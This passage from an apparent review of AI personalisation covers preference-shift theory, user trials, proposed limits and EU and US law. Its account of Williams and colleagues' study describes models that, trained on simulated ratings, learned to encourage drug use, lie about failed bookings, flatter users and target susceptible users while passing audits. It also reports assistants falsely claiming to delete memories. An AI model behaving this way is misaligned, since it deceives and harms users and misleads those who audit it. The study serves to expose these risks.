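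Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, all of which have serious faults. Some reward unwanted influence, and others prevent the system from doing almost anything. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this now but be glad of it afterwards, so the most cautious objective allows the system only to do nothing.

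A short horizon is not a general solution either. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the service less later, so only a system that optimises over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it.

They define influence as the difference between the person's preferences and what those preferences would have been if the system had done nothing. This is hard to measure in experiments on people, because tastes change anyway. Comparing what users want before and after two months with an assistant doesn't show how much of the change the assistant caused.

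### Training on simulated thumbs up

The best-known experiment on whether language models learn to exploit users' reactions is now two years old. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings:

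- A user tells a therapy chatbot that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and rates it well if it supports them.
- A user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- A user is undecided about a risky step, such as trying a cigarette, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly after taking it.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

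Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, say that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the dangers of risky steps and agree with extreme political views. The same training also made larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only a small share of users susceptible, and the rest gave good ratings only to responsible advice. Even when 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while advising everyone else properly. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, but the result also held without that hint.

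Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users were susceptible, an auditor who read 100 conversations at random would see about two involving such users on average, and would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the model that targeted 2 per cent of users and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed conversations as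 examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

Most of these results are not preference shift. The simulated drug user already wanted encouragement and the model learned to give it, an extreme form of the sycophancy described earlier. Only the undecided user resembles Tom, because the model changed what that user did next in order to get better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. They also trained the model on conversations of only one or two turns, because their method became unstable over longer ones. The models are far less capable than today's, and no real person gave a rating. Even so, the study shows that training on users' ratings can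 produce different behaviour for different people, so good average behaviour is poor evidence of how a system treats a few of them.

### Five days of advice about relationships

A system can only benefit from shifting people's preferences if it can actually shift them, and assistants plausibly can. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a system which remembers someone will seem more like a partner in a relationship, because it shares a history with them and another system could not easily replace it. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to. An assistant might therefore learn to use friendliness to get good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's wellbeing, which Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking".

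The Google DeepMind trial of 992 people mentioned in the previous section, which Akbulut and colleagues published in September 2026, tested part of this. One group's model used their answers to a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes and covered personality, values, health, work and recent life events. The memory group's model had a summary of their earlier conversations, which grew each day. The third group's model had no personal information. People in the first two groups rated their model as much better informed about them than people in the third group did.

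The main fears about personalisation did not come true:

- **Closeness.** People chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the model. The averages were 4.22 with the questionnaire, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither, and the differences were not significant.
- **Over-reliance.** After the last session, people listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Ten of its 20 suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The personalised groups did not copy significantly more of these.
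- **Regret.** Neither personalised group regretted sharing information significantly more than the third group did.

Closeness changed more with repeated use, rising by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the rise the chatbot caused. The researchers also set more personal topics as the week went on, from what makes a good relationship on the first day to an old hurt on the fourth, and that alone might have made people feel closer to the model.

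After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the third group to act on the model's advice, by 0.34 points (memory) and 0.39 points (questionnaire) on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a model to know about them so soon. This can't explain the result in the memory group, because its model had nothing to remember on the first day. That model differed from the third group's only in being instructed to personalise its answers, so the instructions may have made the advice less welcome. Willingness rose in every group over the week, and fastest in the questionnaire group.

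Another language model counted how often people revealed opinions, feelings, experiences or facts about themselves. The count rose by about 0.16 a session without personalisation and 0.25 with memory. People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the others did, so they may have been revealing more without noticing. This result and the one on advice are exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues neither listed them as main outcomes in advance nor corrected for the number of tests, so either may be due to chance.

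The questions that came closest to measuring preference shift were about what people considered acceptable. By the end, participants were more accepting of seeking friendship from chatbots and of telling them intimate things. Personalisation made no significant difference to either change. The personalised groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the third group.

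### Four weeks with a friendlier model

A longer trial found that a model's manner can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, through jokes, displays of emotion and claims about its own life. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They randomly assigned each person to one of these versions, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and to emotional or political topics.

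In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Yet people with a friendly version felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the month, they were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their interest at the start. Both effects were strongest with a moderately friendly version. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than that.

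The change in interest is the best evidence here of a preference shift in real people. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the model's behaviour caused the difference in interest between people given friendly and cold versions. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version made no significant difference a month later. The shift in interest doesn't seem to have benefited people, since the friendly versions did not improve their emotional health or social lives.

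Over the month, 23 per cent of participants grew sadder at parting from the model but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They sorted everyone into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, so random variation alone would put some people in this group. The difference between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one.

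Memory again had little effect. It didn't significantly change how much people liked the model or their health. It shifted their view of the model from tool towards friend by 3 points out of 100, while friendliness shifted it by 14. People also found friendly versions without memory more personalised than cold ones. Some of the effects that people attribute to an assistant's knowledge of them may therefore come from its warmth.

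### What five days cannot show

A five-day trial measures first impressions, which were misleading in the four-week trial. In the first week of that trial, the friendly versions were simply more appealing. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. The gap in reliance between people who discussed emotional subjects and those who discussed political ones also grew, from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. If a study of Tom ended after the first month, researchers would record a 3 for ready meals and a 6 for recipes, and conclude that the assistant had no reason to change him.

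The memory in the DeepMind trial was also small. By the last day it covered four conversations on set topics, and the researchers had told the model not to guess at anything people hadn't said. An assistant with years of someone's email can draw on much more. The trial could have missed small effects, because its estimate of memory's effect on closeness is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.23 points to a rise of about 0.28 on the seven-point scale.

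Neither trial tested the process the theory describes, because the models did not learn from participants' reactions. Simulations show that a system can learn to change people when that raises its reward, and the four-week trial shows that a model's behaviour can change what people want. A study that tested both together would have to let an assistant keep training on its users' ratings for months and compare those users with people who had no assistant. Such a study would be risky for participants if the theory is right.

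## Which limits on personalisation are proposed, and whether they would work

Companies already sell assistants that adapt to their users, so they and lawmakers have to set limits without waiting for such a study. The two writers who open this section disagree about how much good personalisation does and how far to trust the companies that provide it, but neither asks for a ban.

### For and against learning individual tastes

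In a June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. She draws on economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She admits that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to preference models, which use numerical scores. She concludes from it only that every way of pooling favours some people over others, so a company that averages its ratings makes a choice about values, even if unintentionally.

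A better argument for her view is that a model that follows the majority on each preference can still get at least one wrong for most people. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers, 60 per cent prefer informal ones and 60 per cent prefer short ones, and these preferences are unrelated. Only about 22 per cent of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) share all three majority preferences. The model would get at least one preference wrong for the other 78 per cent, and all three wrong for about 6 per cent. If minority preferences tend to occur together, it would get at least one wrong for fewer people, but all three wrong for more.

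Gârbacea concludes that personalisation would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style. But imitating what someone wrote is different from giving them answers they prefer. When PRISM-X asked people directly, they rated models with personalised training only slightly above models with pooled training. Although people clearly have different preferences, it is much less certain that current methods can do much to meet them.

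Her reply to the worry about manipulation is weaker. She argues that pooled training manipulates people too, by pushing them all towards the majority's norms. It may well do that, but a model that treats everyone alike can't time a sales pitch to one person's vulnerability, for example by offering a man a burglar alarm on a night when he is alone and frightened.

Bogen makes the opposing case in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. She runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and used to work on AI policy at Meta. Her main concern is what companies will want to do with the information. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company may lose users when a rival releases a better one, but users are less likely to leave an assistant that has learned about them for two years. The company also needs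 money for computing, and it has the data to steer people towards a sponsor's product or keep them talking. Someone may use one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting, and Bogen asks what would stop the assistant from drawing on all three when it negotiates with a life insurer.

The comparison with social media is strongest on incentives, since Meta and OpenAI have both announced advertising that appears alongside conversations with their assistants or is based on them. The comparison is weaker on effects. Bogen writes that video recommendations led people towards extreme ideas, but the YouTube-style experiments described earlier found no such effect, at least in the short term.

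She also points out that it is hard to check whether companies keep to their limits. Safety tests usually examine a model by itself, but a personalised assistant's behaviour also depends on the information it has stored about the user. An auditor who opens a new account sees only how the assistant behaves before it has stored any. Gârbacea's plan relies on independent audits, but without a right of access, auditors can work only when the company lets them. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its personalised advertising, saying they had violated users' privacy, which the researchers disputed.

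### Legal limits, company limits and the user's choice

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), written before ChatGPT had a memory, proposes a way to divide up these decisions. It begins with a list of benefits and risks, many of which come in pairs. For example, an assistant that is useful enough to rely on can make people dependent on it. Earlier sections cover most of the risks, but some concern who gains and who loses. People who can't afford a good assistant may miss out. If assistants instead become a cheap substitute for doctors and lawyers, poorer people may have to settle for them while richer people see a human. The list also includes profiling, which covers predicting preferences from similar users because this sorts people into categories without their consent.

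*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) revises the list but does not rank the risks by probability or severity. A regulator could therefore use it to decide what to look for, but not what to deal with first.

Their policy has three tiers:

- **Tier One** covers output that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence or child abuse material. The company that provides the model must block it.
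- **Tier Two** covers rules that the model's provider, or a company that builds an application on it, chooses to add. These can forbid something or require something, such as several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
- **Tier Three** covers whatever the user wants within those limits.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. Suppose Rosa, who campaigns for rent control, tells her assistant, "Always argue for rent control, and never give me the landlords' side." Her request is legal, so Tier One allows it. Whether Tier Two allows it depends on the company. In the 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues suggest that assistants might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism but not Rosa's request. In the 2024 version, they accept that one developer might permit far-left or far-right assistants while another allows only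 centrist ones. If Rosa's provider insists on several viewpoints, she can switch providers, or download an open model and run it without any Tier Two rules.

The framework therefore determines who decides about Rosa's assistant, but not what they should decide. A sensible provider would consider what she is using it for. A campaign speech is supposed to be one-sided, and an unpersonalised assistant would write it that way too. But if she asks what happened to rents and the supply of flats in cities that tried rent control, giving her only half the findings would mislead her and leave her badly prepared for her next debate. The provider could apply her instruction to speeches and leaflets but not to factual questions, and tell her so when she gives the instruction.

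Rosa asked for a one-sided assistant, but another assistant might notice her campaign and start leaving out the landlords' case without telling her. Tier Three is for preferences that the user decides on, so on a strict reading it doesn't permit this. In practice the boundary is less clear, because Kirk and colleagues also expect assistants to learn from ratings. Someone who gives high marks to agreeable answers for a year may never realise that she was choosing how the assistant would answer her.

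### Asking people, and showing them their profiles

An assistant that asks about preferences instead of inferring them is less likely to stereotype people or draw conclusions they would resent. Participants in PRISM-X also found active methods more acceptable than passive ones. But giving feedback takes users' time. Kirk and colleagues describe it as volunteer labour that benefits the company, and they worry that minorities would have to do the most, because the default answers suit them least. Ratings also can't show whether people would have liked an answer they never saw.

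Gârbacea suggests that a system should ask users what they prefer only when it is unsure. How unsure depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier example, a system was 69 per cent confident about how a newcomer would like a blood test explained, so it would guess wrong 31 times in 100. If a badly pitched explanation is ten times as annoying as a question, guessing is on average 3.1 times as annoying as asking, so the system should ask. It should guess when a mistake would hardly matter, as in the choice between "Hi" and "Hello".

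Letting people see and edit their profiles would allow them to correct mistakes and outdated facts. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend. The assistant wrongly concludes that the user no longer has the allergy, which affects its later recommendations. The user could correct this if the profile were stored as text, but not if it were stored as a user embedding, which people can't read. Gârbacea therefore wants companies to use preference models that people can inspect, though these could be somewhat less accurate.

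Even readable notes may not give users much control. When Bogen's team asked assistants to delete memories, they sometimes claimed to have done so but, when pressed, revealed that they were only suppressing the information. This is weak evidence, because Bogen doesn't give the details and a reader who tried this with ChatGPT couldn't reproduce the result. A more general problem is that users have to know which note is causing trouble, and nothing in an accurate note about a cruise would show them that it affects advice on pay.

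### Keeping data on the device, and dividing memory by topic

If the profile stays on a person's phone, the company can't easily sell it, lose it or use it to choose advertisements. Gârbacea also recommends federated learning, in which each device trains on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about the owner, so engineers would need to add differential privacy, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

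Storing the profile on the user's device would only partly protect privacy. The leading models are too large to run on a phone, so the phone would have to send the relevant parts of the profile to the company with each request. Local storage also wouldn't stop the assistant from revealing private information in what it writes, such as mentioning a user's gambling counselling in an email to his manager.

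Dividing memory by topic would help him more. If the assistant can't search his health records while it writes to his employer, it can't copy a letter from the counsellor into the prompt. This barrier is in the search software, so it doesn't depend on the model to withhold private information. PrivacyBench gives some support for this approach, because the search step in its tests often fetched secrets that the other party had no right to know.

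However, such barriers work only between topics. The models in CIMemories usually identified which area of life a task concerned, but then shared the wrong details within it. A barrier around health also wouldn't cover a booking code that becomes sensitive months later, or a question about consolidating loans. And some good advice requires information from another topic. The assistant that warned the woman about her café needed the lease she had uploaded for another purpose, and an assistant that plans a dinner should have access to information about an allergy.

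### Requiring more than one view

Gârbacea's remedy for filter bubbles is to let the system please the user only among answers that are varied enough. In symbols, the system would choose the answer y that gives

the highest r_u(x, y), provided that D(y) ≥ d,

where r_u is the user's predicted score, D measures the variety in the answer and d is the minimum. For the town that closed its high street, D could count how many of the four results an answer mentions, with d set at four.

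Few subjects have an agreed list of four results. For rent control, somebody has to decide which positions to include, and each one makes the answer longer. Requiring two sides on every subject would also make some answers worse. Most of the assistants that Timoneda tested gave every user the same position on climate change, and they shouldn't have to balance it with a false one.

Experiments give a little guidance on applying such a rule. In the PRISK test, an instruction restored only some of the options that personalised answers had left out, so a company would probably have to check finished answers. The rule might help, since Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. But too much balance may also have a drawback. Gârbacea cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which neutral essays on a contested question became nearly 70 per cent more common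 after extensive use of a language model.

### Whether style can vary while facts stay the same

The compromise that seems most popular is to personalise how an assistant writes but not the facts it gives. Gârbacea sorts an assistant's behaviour into three groups. Tone, length, format and level of expertise can vary freely. Personalisation needs safeguards when the subject is value-laden or the user is vulnerable. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of anything that could harm other people must be the same for everyone.

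Limiting personalisation to style would stop an assistant from telling a climate sceptic that the planet isn't warming, and compliance is easy to test by asking the same question from several accounts. But the limit's effectiveness depends on style having little effect on what people learn or want, and several findings in earlier sections suggest otherwise.

Length is the simplest example. A shorter answer has to leave something out, and P-DPO followed a preference for short summaries to the point of writing no summary at all. Adapting to a user's level of expertise has the same problem, because the assistant that leaves out command-line instructions for a retired network administrator also withholds information. Gârbacea counts emphasis as style too, although emphasis alone can slant an account, as in the high street example. Even tone can matter, since a friendlier manner made people in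 the four-week trial more interested in AI companionship.

The line also rules out personalisation that people need, because some facts should depend on the person. Someone with kidney disease who asks about a painkiller needs a safety-critical warning that most people don't. Giving everyone the same answer would mean either burying that warning in a long list or leaving it out.

A better rule would let the assistant vary what it mentions to each user, but not what it treats as true. It also couldn't omit anything that would probably change the user's decision. It could skip the kidney warning for a healthy person, but not the liability clause for the woman with the café. This rule is harder to enforce than a ban on false statements, because an auditor has to know what the user was deciding.

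### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. A personalised assistant does this whenever it predicts what its user will like. The law permits profiling if the company has a valid legal basis, such as consent, and treats people fairly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fairness rules out processing that people wouldn't expect or that misleads them. Loomba and Leong add that companies must keep personal data accurate and correct mistakes on request. People can object to profiling for direct marketing, and Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

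The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which a company may use only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this category includes data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. In 2024 it ruled that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. An assistant that infers a pregnancy from questions about morning sickness is therefore very likely handling health data.

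These rules may soon change. In October, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Their position would keep the current definition of personal data and add safeguards to a proposed exception that would let companies process sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position.

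The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
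4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if significant harm is involved. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* states that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. The guidelines, which are not binding, also say that chatbot providers should build in safeguards before release.

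The midnight offer on burglar alarms would probably be legal under these rules. It arguably meets the first three conditions, but overpaying for an alarm is hardly significant harm. The free bet for the man with a gambling problem is more likely to be banned, because he could lose his savings. If his problem doesn't count as a disability, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis suggests that the first ban could still apply, since it can cover vulnerabilities that the second ban doesn't list.

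The ban could apply to a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, like the simulated therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use. The provider would have a defence if the result was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. The ban would be much harder to apply to Tom's drift towards ready meals, because nobody could easily show significant harm or prove that the assistant caused the change.

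Amendments in 2026 did not fill these gaps. The additions that took effect on 2 December concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

On 11 November the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban manipulative design on any trader's website or app. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would also extend to all traders the ban on targeting advertisements using sensitive data or profiles of children, which already applies to online platforms. Personalised prices would be illegal if they were likely to harm someone whom the trader knew to be a child or vulnerable, but traders wouldn't have to find out who is vulnerable. The proposal also leaves out a broader ban on advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, although the Commission's own impact assessment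 had favoured one. That ban might have covered the gambler. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

### What American law requires

California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to regulating what an assistant concludes about its users. As Loomba and Leong point out, it treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so Californians can ask larger businesses to disclose, correct or delete them. In 2022 the state's attorney general said the right to see inferences applies whether a business drew them from its own records or from outside sources.

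Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect in 2024, covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. It generally requires consent to collect this information unless the company needs it to provide a service the person asked for. Several other states, including Colorado and Virginia, let people opt out of profiling for decisions with significant effects, such as decisions about loans or jobs.

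Federal law offers narrower protection. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but usually not the company that runs an assistant someone chooses to tell about an illness. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company promised that advertisers wouldn't influence its assistant's answers and then let them, the commission could treat that as deception.

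### Inferences that fall between the rules

Most of these laws give people rights over information about themselves, so they don't fully cover predictions based on peer data. Ana, who let a company learn from her conversations about Parkinson's disease, can ask it to delete them. But the finding that people with the disease are much more likely to ask the same three questions isn't about any identifiable person, so neither Ana nor the bus driver has a right to have it removed.

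The law applies again once the company uses the finding to estimate that the driver has a 9 per cent chance of having Parkinson's. In the EU, he could argue that the estimate is health data, although the ruling on medicines set no minimum probability. His right to correct errors would be of little use because, even if he is healthy, 9 per cent is the right figure for people who asked what he asked.

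A user embedding is even harder to challenge, because nobody can tell the user which of its numbers is wrong. If the system gave someone an answer because they resembled another user, a full explanation might reveal that other user's preferences. This could conflict with the GDPR's rule that the right of access must not harm other people's rights.

The assistant might also start giving him the kind of answers that people with Parkinson's tend to like without ever storing an estimate. The company would still be processing his data, so the GDPR would apply, but he would find no note to read or delete. Changing the wording of an answer is unlikely to count as a decision with significant effects, and the AI Act's bans wouldn't apply without significant harm. He would have a stronger case against a bus company whose software rejected his job application.
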